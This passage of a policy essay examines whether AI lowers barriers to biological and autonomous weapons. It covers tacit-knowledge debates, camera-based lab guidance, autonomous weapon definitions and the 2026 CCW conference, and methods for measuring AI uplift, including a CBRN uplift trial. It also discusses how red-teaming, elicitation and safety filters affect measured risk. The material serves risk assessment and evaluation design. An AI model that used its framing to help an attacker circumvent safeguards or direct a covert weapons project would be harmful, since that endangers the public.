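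*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that management, organisational structure and social environment influenced the outcome of Aum Shinrikyo's programme, as they did in state programmes, and that secrecy made the work harder. A covert programme keeps its people apart, so someone may not know that a colleague has already solved their problem. Leaders also prefer loyalty to competence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in an interview that a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme because the head of the programme trusted him.

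An AI system could make it considerably easier for a covert organisation to share knowledge internally while staying secret. It could follow the whole project while each person knew only one piece, and it could pass solutions between groups without introducing them to each other. Past failures caused by bad organisation are therefore weak evidence that an AI-directed programme would fail too.

The premises also do not fully support the conclusion, because an AI system would not have to transmit a skill if it could make people practise until they had it. The Manhattan Project's designers had no tacit knowledge of bomb-making to inherit, and they acquired it by doing the work. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme rather than stopping it, causing more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. Governments can use that time to discover the programme and respond,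 so an AI system that only shortened the wait would still do harm.

### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the argument most directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, an American research organisation. They say that safety assessments have relied on tacit knowledge and inadequate tests, and may have created a false sense of security. One reassuring assessment, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), had found that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Its reasons included the many physical steps between information and harm.

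*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that Brent and McKelvey start from the definition of tacit knowledge, which excludes anything somebody has put into words. They therefore divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a language model could give guidance on each. They call the parts a model can describe "elements of success", which range from acquiring materials to carrying out technical procedures.

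Brent and McKelvey's historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb and killed 77 people in 2011. He had no scientific training. He learned from the internet, made choices his sources left open, solved problems along the way and kept detailed notes. Brent and McKelvey judge that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also talked with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Those models are now far behind the best, so if the method is sound, the finding understates what current systems can explain.

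AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* also reports that several models outscored most expert virologists on a written test of troubleshooting failed experiments, a skill often cited as one that only experience can teach. The Belfer Center lists substitution for "previously tacit knowledge" among the ways AI lowers barriers in the near term. An earlier version of the RAND paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), said that existing tests overlook the help AI gives to people who already have skills, and warned that it might be too late for better tests to make much difference.

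Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this type of argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but objects to treating all of it that way. Some skills are unconscious, so the people who have them cannot describe them. Others are spread across a team or are part of an organisation's habits, and no single member has them all. She adds that a novice cannot tell good AI guidance from bad, and that even faultless instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship rather than reading.

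The objection about bad guidance gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but the objection about local conditions does not, because a model that sees only text has to rely on what the novice thinks to report about the laboratory.

Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined person can acquire skill without a teacher, but not that the skill was unnecessary or that he got it by reading online. He learned partly by making attempts and correcting them. His case is also limited as evidence because he worked with chemicals, which behave more consistently than living things, and because a fair estimate would have to count the people who tried something similar and gave up.

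The conversations about poliovirus tested only what the models could explain, and a correct explanation does not show that a beginner could do the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interview includes a harmless example. Soviet physicists used to report measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Cold War, a visitor from Russia showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease the thread holding the sapphire with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Although the trick can be described in one sentence, the British scientists experimented for about a year before they could match the results.

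Brent and McKelvey have the better case against the first premise as it stands, because much of the knowledge people called tacit can be described. Equipment also replaces some of it over time. Dennis recalls that PCR, a method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, whereas scientists now buy a machine and learn to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that machines and kits create new problems that take expertise to recognise. The remaining disagreement is about how much skill people still need once the rest has been described or automated, and whether an AI system can help them acquire it.

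### A system that watches

The second premise assumes that an AI system works only with words. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* makes a related assumption about systems for detecting weapons programmes, which is that they handle data people can quantify or codify and miss the tacit side of the work. A system with a camera may detect that a beginner is holding something wrongly or has skipped a step, even if the beginner is unaware of the mistake.

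Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, built such a system for a Harvard cleanroom used to make very small electronic devices. A headset records the scene and the user's hands and direction of gaze. Several AI models identify the current step, compare it with the procedure and display advice or warnings to the user. Beginners with the headset completed the tasks about as well as experienced users, while those with only the equipment manuals made mistakes or could not finish. In one coating task, the beginners with the headset produced a film of the right thickness at the first attempt. The system also recognised four kinds of serious error with an average accuracy of 96%.

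This is a counterexample to the second premise. Part of the system's guidance came from recordings of experts at work, which it matched to each step of the procedure. A recording can capture an expert's timing and hand movements without anyone having to describe them, so the skill passed from expert to beginner without being written down.

But the system relied on recordings of someone who already knew how to do the task, which limits what the result can support. An AI system directing unfamiliar work would have no such demonstration. Lin and colleagues did report one case closer to discovery, in which their system revised the method for making a brain probe after a soft layer proved hard to transfer. The probe eventually worked, but the system was collaborating with researchers at the time. Cleanrooms also suit AI guidance unusually well because cameras can read the machines' settings and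 instruments can measure the products' dimensions.

In early 2024, an interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a system that could look at cells and judge whether they were healthy. She did not think it possible, because scientists learn to see when cells "look happy" without being able to explain how. Her answer now looks too confident, since a model can learn from images without any explanation of what is in them. But success in a cleanroom does not show whether a system could judge living material well enough to direct the work.

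More recent studies show how unreliable general-purpose systems have been at watching and demonstrating:

- *LabRobFail* (2026) tested models on recordings of laboratory robots. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 52% on detecting failures, 39% on classifying them and 16% on locating when they happened.
- *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a review of AI that interprets first-person video, describes models as brittle at catching mistakes while they are happening, which is the ability an assistant most needs.
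- *LabInstruct* (2026) asked eight leading video models to produce laboratory demonstrations. The scenes looked right, but the models often left out, reordered or obscured the necessary actions.

Romero-Severson and colleagues encountered a cruder version of the problem while planning their own trial. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A text-based reasoning model did not make this mistake, though users complained that its answers were too long.

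Weapons production would no longer depend on manual work by people if robots could do that work, but they cannot yet replace people. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a model that controls a laboratory robot and can attempt a fixed procedure, but the model does not revise the procedure in response to measurements or decide when the goal has been met.

The second premise is therefore false as a claim about what AI can ever do, though it fairly describes many systems in use. A government that relies on the premise is depending on a technical shortcoming that developers are trying to remove for good commercial reasons.

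### What would decide the matter

The Soviet anthrax transfer suggests a test. Researchers could ask four groups of beginners with similar equipment to reproduce a harmless biological process that one laboratory has mastered and others find difficult. The first group would get the full written documentation. The second would also get an AI system that communicates in text, and the third an AI system that watches and corrects the work. The fourth would get the documentation and a long visit from the scientists who developed the process.

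Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend testing with a task that very few people can complete without AI, divided into segments so that researchers can see where each attempt fails, and scored without relying on an observer's opinion. In their pilot, experts helped participants who got stuck, which a test of independent direction could not allow. The watching system should have no recordings of the original scientists, or it would be passing on their skill rather than replacing it. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a study of smart glasses, recommends measuring such systems by completion time, rework and first-pass quality instead of by how accurately they recognise objects. The test would also have to run for months, because the historical argument is about how long skill takes to acquire.

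If the group with text guidance did as well as the group with expert visitors, Brent and McKelvey would be right that text could teach the skill needed for that process. If only the group with the watching system matched the visited group, the process would require skill that the text guidance didn't convey, but AI could still teach it, and the second premise would fail. The experiment would most strongly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position if both AI groups were still failing after months in which the visited group had succeeded. That result would hold only for the systems tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improved. They would also need to test more than one organism, since her evidence suggests that skill with one does little to predict skill with another.

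## Whether autonomous weapons belong under the same threshold

The need for laboratory skill has held back biological weapons programmes, but building an armed drone takes little of it. Shops sell most of the parts, and much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, which AI systems are good at writing. An AI system might therefore be able to direct the production of autonomous weapons well before biological ones. None of the company thresholds compared earlier names autonomous weapons, although Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers weapons development in general.

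### Making, controlling and commanding weapons

A threshold for directing production concerns only the system that runs the project that makes the weapon. It does not cover the controller, which is the software inside the weapon that reads its sensors and picks a target. Nor does it cover command software, which coordinates individual weapons by combining reports from the field, assigning targets and deciding what to send against them.

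These roles call for different abilities, so success in one is weak evidence of ability in another. A weapon's controller has to react quickly on a small computer, often without a radio link. A system that directs production can take weeks over a decision, but it has to find out why prototypes fail. People confuse the roles partly because one AI model could fill all of them, and partly because the controller is one of the things the project has to produce.

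Ukraine's Delta command software connects around 400 types of drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of these drones each month. People still choose what to strike, but CSIS expects software of this kind to take over that decision soon and wants the Pentagon to count it as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Even under that definition, an AI system that ran a weapons factory would not count as an autonomous weapon.

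### The competing definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A guided missile that flies itself to a target a person has chosen is semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities.

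The International Committee of the Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, often under human supervision. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), however, says lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development. The two accounts differ partly because CRS puts weapons that an operator monitors and can halt in a separate category.

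The United Nations definition comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In September 2026 the group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components operating together that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated".

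*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, argues that removing those words matters. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station would have fallen outside the older wording. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data into targeting. The group's chair said that the two phrases meant the same thing. On either reading, the components must help find and attack a target, and an AI system that directs weapons production does not do this.

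The Pentagon's definition may change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but there has been no public report of a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours an update but observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

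### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover the technology. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

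*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a philanthropic group that had pressed for negotiations, calls the result a setback. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

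Binding international rules on autonomous weapons are therefore unlikely before the end of 2028, and may never come. The talks also concern how the weapons behave and how armed forces test and use them, so even a successful treaty on those lines would not limit how much AI can help make them.

### The case for a shared threshold

Acquiring drones involves no obstacle comparable to obtaining fissile material for nuclear weapons. CSIS describes aerial drones as "commoditized" and says buying them is the easy part. It says the hard part is the software that lets many drones work together. If so, an AI system that could write and correct that software would supply the scarce input.

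Autonomy also reduces the number of people an attack needs. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer and a commander. At that ratio, flying a hundred drones at once would take 300 to 600 people, far more than most terrorist groups could recruit or keep secret. If the drones chose their own targets, a handful of people might be enough. The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction includes future weapons of comparable effect, and enough autonomous drones could arguably qualify.

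The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists could use them.

It is unclear how close this danger is. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest. But later in the same analysis, it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. If states at war, with large engineering staffs, are only now reaching this point, a small group with an AI agent is probably not ahead of them. However, a group that did not care whom it killed could accept many more errors than an army could.

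### The case against

Biological and chemical weapons are illegal almost everywhere, so an attempt to produce one is nearly always a crime. Autonomous weapons are under no such general ban. CRS notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), carrying an AFP report, describes countries as already doing both. The Pentagon wants more of them, faster, and *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the new command is meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion. A US developer that promised to halt work when its model could help produce these weapons would be treating a capability its own government is trying to buy as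 an emergency.

The ICRC, one of the leading advocates of regulation, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It would still allow the use of other autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, so factories could lawfully go on making weapons for that purpose.

Autonomous weapons could still belong under the same threshold even though states can lawfully produce them, because a threshold can depend on who receives the AI system's help. CBRN thresholds, for example, cover nuclear weapons even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to hold them.

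The lack of an agreed harm level is a more serious problem. The only casualty minimum in the three definitions is the UN text's reference to loss of life, so one modified drone that could kill one person would qualify under all of them. Simply adding "or autonomous weapons" to a list of CBRN weapons would put that drone in the same category as a nerve agent. California's casualty figure would exclude the single drone, but a group with many drones might exceed that figure while remaining far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

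Ordinary drone manufacture is also very similar to autonomous weapons production. A drone that searches a hillside for a lost walker has to navigate, recognise a person and decide where to go next, all without a pilot. A model good enough to direct that project would have most of the software ability needed for the weapon. Developers of biological models face a similar overlap, but here it includes much of commercial robotics. Useful models that pose little danger would cross a threshold based on the shared ability.

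These objections count more against a shared threshold than against any threshold for autonomous weapons. A separate threshold could set its own harm level and specify the actor, for example a small group that becomes able to attack with many weapons at once without an operator for each. Crossing it could then trigger checks on customers and monitoring of use, without restricting lawful manufacture.

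### A state factory managed by AI

Suppose a defence ministry owns a factory making autonomous weapons. An AI system orders the parts, assigns the work and revises the design when a test fails. Engineers on the staff approve its decisions.

An assessor could test whether the AI system is directing production by giving it technical problems that the factory's engineers had already solved, withholding their answers, and counting how many it solved alone. The assessor could also check the factory's records for how often engineers overruled the system and whether this improved the product. Uplift would be measured separately, since the ministry could make weapons before it had the system. The assessor would measure changes in output per worker, the share of defective weapons, and the time from a new design to a working product.

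The assessor would also need to know whether human review was keeping up. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. Changes to how a weapon operates, such as those from machine learning, require new tests. If the AI system revised the software every week, testing could become the slowest step in production, and managers would be tempted to skip it. The assessor could measure the share of changes that people tested before the weapons left the factory, and check whether staff could stop production against the system's plan. The June memorandum has a similar requirement for military AI, which CSIS summarises as the ability to monitor outcomes and take corrective action.

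All of this assumes the ministry cooperates. A government worried about another state's factory would have to infer most of it from intelligence on output and staffing.

### A small group with a coding agent

Suppose that five people buy commercial drones and have an AI coding agent adapt the software so that the drones choose their own targets. The assessor's main problem is the baseline, because hobbyists and companies have published a great deal of drone software, and a group that includes a competent programmer might manage without the agent. The assessor should therefore compare similar groups with and without the agent, and let all of them use public software.

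The test could be harmless. Each group would try to get unarmed drones to find and photograph coloured markers on a closed site, with nobody steering. Assessors would count the markers found, the false identifications, the times a person had to step in and the number of drones one person could run. To test for independent direction, the groups would have to consist of people who could not program, so that only the agent could correct the software. Because the test would leave out weaponisation, a pass would not show that a group could finish a weapon.

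The ability needed to pass would also be useful for search and rescue. A pass could show a developer that the ability exists, but the developer would have to look at the customer and the request to judge whether somebody was misusing it. The developer of an open-weight model could not check either. US munitions export rules may apply to the finished weapon, but they would not help an assessor work out how much the agent had contributed.

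If the five people steered each drone by hand, the drones would not be autonomous weapons under any of the definitions, even if the agent had directed all the work. With five drones, the harm might be much the same whether or not people steered them. The difference grows with the number of drones, so an assessor should record how many weapons each person can use at once, as well as whether the weapons meet a definition.

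There appears to be no public evaluation of an AI system's ability to direct production in either case. The Pentagon's tests are the closest in subject. Under the directive, testers check that a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts to it, and that it completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon would get the same result whether people or an AI system had designed it. The annual report that Congress requires on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons also covers only the weapons, not the AI systems that help to make them.

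## Uplift: what it is and how it can be measured

Uplift is the increase in people's chance of success that is due to an AI agent. An assessor can measure it by comparing drone builders who have the agent with those who don't. Most of the company thresholds compared earlier depend on uplift, since "significantly help" and "meaningful assistance" only make sense relative to what people could do without the AI.

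Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute uses it for help to people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which is a different quantity because it involves no comparison between people.

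### Difference and ratio

If p₀ is the chance of success without the AI system and p₁ the chance with it, there are two simple ways to express uplift:

- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ / p₀

A group whose chance rises from 2% to 10% has gained eight percentage points and is five times as likely to succeed.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure. It is easy to understand, and because it has no units, researchers can compare studies that score their participants in different ways. But it works badly for actors who are already capable. Someone with a 60% chance of success can't become more than 1.67 times as likely to succeed, since no chance exceeds 100%. The paper gives a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. No actor with a baseline chance above 20% could reach it, so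 a rule based on that figure would overlook most competent state programmes.

The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds without AI, because it becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the system has given people a new capability. In a small trial, it may only mean that one person was lucky. Suppose that none of 20 people succeed without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it. The ratio is infinite, but even if AI made no difference, a single success would fall in the AI group half the time.

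The difference between two success rates is misleading when both are tiny and many people might try. An increase from 0.01% to 0.1% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but over 100,000 attempts it raises the expected number of successes from 10 to 100.

The two measures can rank groups in opposite orders, as they did for the invented novice and state programme earlier. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that an AI system able to coach people through laboratory work would raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus from about 1% to 11%. Among biologists with laboratory PhDs, the share would rise from about 20% to 40%. The graduates gain more by ratio (eleven times against two) and the biologists gain more by difference (20 points against 10). Which gain matters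 more also depends on the size of each group. Righetti counts roughly 20 million of these graduates and 150,000 of these biologists, so the coaching would add about two million capable graduates and 30,000 capable biologists. These figures are estimates rather than trial results.

Readers can work out either measure from a study that publishes both success rates, but they can't work out the baseline from a ratio alone. The ratio also may not compare success rates. The formula in Vaccaro and colleagues uses "performance", which can be accuracy, speed or a mark for quality, and a plan that gets twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

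### The choices behind a figure

Any figure for uplift depends on decisions about the participants, the baseline, the task, the elicitation, the grading and how large an effect must be to count. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people who had run uplift studies how they made these decisions. Six of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were about biology.

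Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for uplift trials, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and more to lose. Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial that recruits beginners in both biology and AI may therefore understate what an attacker could do after months of practice with AI.

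The usual comparison group has the internet but no AI system. This was easier to arrange a few years ago. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. If the comparison group gets AI help in either way, the measured uplift shrinks even though the AI system being tested is no less capable. Some researchers have given participants restricted laptops, or offered an amnesty at the end so that anyone who cheated can admit it and have their results excluded.

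Researchers have to choose tasks narrow enough to study, and an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also have to use proxies, which are harmless tasks that test skills a dangerous task would need, and a proxy may leave out the difficulty that matters in the dangerous task.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A participant who gets a refusal, or who has only a plain chat window, may see much less than the model can do. Vaccaro and colleagues list things that could raise uplift, including user training, better tools around the model, more computing time per answer and further training of the model on the subject. The model can also change during a trial. One team found that the model it was studying refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer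 access the earlier version.

Someone has to grade any outcome that isn't simply success or failure. Graders who know which participants had access to AI may let their expectations of it affect their scores. Even graders who don't know may reward fluent or lengthy writing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this as a way for AI to raise scores without raising ability.

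Researchers disagree most about how strong the evidence has to be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that new causal claims meet a significance level of 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, and they want trials with a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. After their laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of testing for a single yes-or-no answer.

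A description is more useful for understanding the risk, but a company that has promised to act at a threshold eventually needs a yes-or-no answer. Getting one requires many participants when success is rare. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 75 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25% at the 0.05 level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, also a fivefold increase, takes about 470 in each group, or about 710 at the 0.005 level. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. A study of that size that finds "no significant uplift" could easily have missed a fivefold increase.

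### From one stage to a whole project

Most trials test one part of a project. To estimate the effect on the whole, analysts can treat the project as a chain in which every stage has to succeed. If the stages are independent, the overall chance of success P is the product of the stages' success rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In an invented project with five stages, each with a success rate of 0.5, the overall chance of success is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If an AI system raises one stage to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 5.6%. Even perfect help with that stage would only double the original chance, to 6.3%. If the system raises all five stages to 0.7, the overall chance is 16.8%. A modest improvement at every stage therefore helps far more than a large improvement at one.

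In this example, if a government's trial of a single stage finds that the stage becomes 1.8 times as likely to succeed, the government can infer that the whole project also becomes 1.8 times as likely to succeed, provided the other stages stay the same. It can't apply the percentage-point gain to the whole project in the same way, because a gain of 40 points at one stage adds only 2.5 points overall.

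Righetti's model works this way, with added terms for how many people would try and how many might die. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% today, and would be about 1% if AI could coach people in both the laboratory work and the planning and nobody took countermeasures. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range for the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting attacks.

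The assumption that the stages are independent is often wrong. Suppose half of all groups are competent and succeed at each stage 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at every stage is 0.5, so the chain model still gives 3.1%. But the competent groups finish 59% of their projects and the others almost none, so the overall success rate is about 30%. Multiplying averages from separate trials with different participants could miss this correlation between stages completely. Researchers can avoid the problem by following the same people from start to finish, or by measuring each stage only among those who completed the one before.

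Dependence between stages can also make a project harder than the chain suggests. A product that barely passes one stage may cause a failure two stages later, and a trial that gives participants good materials at the start of each stage would not detect this. Using an AI system adds another dependence, because the same model error can spoil several stages.

The simple chain also allows only one attempt at each stage. A group that could recognize its failures and make three independent attempts at each stage would succeed at each stage 87.5% of the time and at the whole project 51% of the time. An AI system that helped people notice failures and try again could therefore raise their chance of success more than one that improved their first attempt.

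Attackers also look at the defences and choose whatever route seems most likely to achieve their aims. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised an American government model of bioterrorism for treating these decisions as random events. It recommended modelling terrorists as opponents who make decisions, for example by calculating which attack would do the most damage once the defender had committed its resources. AI help with one route may therefore lead attackers to abandon another, and better chances of success may lead more people to try. Righetti allows for the second effect by assuming that science and engineering graduates would attempt attacks twice as often.

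### The Amazon study

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and CBRN specialists at Nemesys Insights published one of the largest uplift studies so far, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They tested an unnamed model before its release and tried to give measurable definitions to terms in safety frameworks, such as Amazon's "reliably".

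Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts of the study needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear part had no minimum coursework requirement. Plans had to cover several stages of an attack and, outside the nuclear part, aim for at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved obtaining and smuggling material rather than building a weapon, so it did not measure whether AI helps with nuclear production.

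Four further criteria concern the model, which had to meet all of them to count as exceeding the threshold:

- Material uplift. At least one score had to improve by 10% or more of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.
- Expert-level instruction. Graders had to rate at least 10% of the AI help they assessed as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a relevant PhD.
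- Interactive instruction. More than 70% of the plans written with AI had to draw on technical instructions from the model, which the researchers identified by keywords.
- Reliability. The estimated chances of delivering the weapon and causing mass casualties had to exceed limits based on how far real plots had got in the past.

The study had 527 usable participants out of more than 7,000 people invited, although its listed group sizes add up to 531. The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first group spent a day planning with only internet search, then revised their plans on a second day with the model. The other two groups took part for one day. One used only search, and the other had the model from the start.

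This design separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when a model helps to create a plan, and is measured by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when a model helps to refine an existing plan, and is measured by comparing the first group's two versions. In at least one domain, the two moved in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one could have misled readers.

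Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. Facilitators had removed remarks that would have revealed its use. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security assessed each plan, and the researchers brought in one or two more when the scores were far apart.

| Domain | Search then AI / search only / AI only | Material uplift | AI help rated expert-level | Chance of delivery (limit) | Chance of mass casualties (limit) |
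|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear (smuggling) | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological plans met every criterion, and Gupta and colleagues describe that result as slightly above the threshold. The model gave expert-level instruction often enough to meet that criterion in all four domains, so the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. The chemical help was rated expert-level slightly more often than the radiological help, but it produced no material uplift.

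Amazon then trained the model further to resist misuse and updated its content filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is good evidence that the measures reduced the help people received. It does not show that the model had lost the underlying ability, and this difference would matter if someone obtained the model's parameters.

The negative results are weaker evidence against uplift than they look, for two reasons. The researchers corrected strictly for the number of comparisons they made, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can conceal real risks. They also required uplift to appear in both kinds of planning, although a real attacker would need only one. But requiring both does protect against mistaking the effect of extra work for uplift from AI. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without AI, so some of the revisionist uplift may have come from four more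 hours of work.

The reliability limits also differ by weapon type. The radiological limit for delivery is 7% because only three of 42 known radiological plots ended in the use of a weapon. The radiological plans would have failed under the biological limit of 26%. The finding of material uplift does not depend on these limits, because it comes from comparing the groups.

### What a graded plan can show

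A study of written plans can cover all four types of weapon without anyone handling anything dangerous. Because the graders did not know who had used AI, higher scores for the AI-assisted plans are reasonable evidence that the model improved them as documents. Missing or mistaken steps are also informative, since an expert can recognise them without watching anyone attempt the plan.

The graders' estimates of success are much less reliable. For the biological plans, the technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 7% and the security specialists put it at 25%. For mass casualties, the figures were 2.6% and about 20%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two averages, which kept the biological plans below both limits. With the security specialists' figures, the chance of mass casualties would have been almost five times its limit, and the chance of delivery just below its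 own.

For chemical weapons, the technical experts gave the same average estimate, 11%, for delivering the weapon and for causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivered weapon would hurt at least 100 people. In the historical data that the researchers used for their limits, about 5% of the chemical plots that reached the point of use hurt that many. The scores may still rank plans sensibly, but it would be unwise to read them as probabilities.

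A written plan also doesn't show whether its author could carry it out, because writing it doesn't require noticing and correcting failed steps. The Soviet anthrax transfer showed that a team with 400 pages of documentation can still fail for years. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans and that the experts' judgements are projections. This problem especially affects the radiological finding, because describing how to get guarded material is much easier than getting it.

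The test can also underestimate the risk. Participants had six hours on the first day, while a real attacker could take months, ask the model about each failure and improve the plan. A low score for a day's work is therefore weak reassurance about what a persistent person could achieve.

### Should uplift be the core measure?

Vaccaro and colleagues want companies to measure directly how much their models help people, since companies have promised to act when their models "significantly help" them. They argue that the usual tests leave out the person. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, measure what a model knows. When companies do involve people, they mostly ask them to judge the model's answers rather than use them. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful material out of a model, but the exercise usually ends once they have it, so it doesn't show whether a user could have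 done anything with the material or found it with a search engine.

One proposal would have every study include people using only ordinary tools, the AI system on its own, and people using the system. It also calls for researchers to register their methods in advance, in a secure system run by government AI institutes if the details are sensitive.

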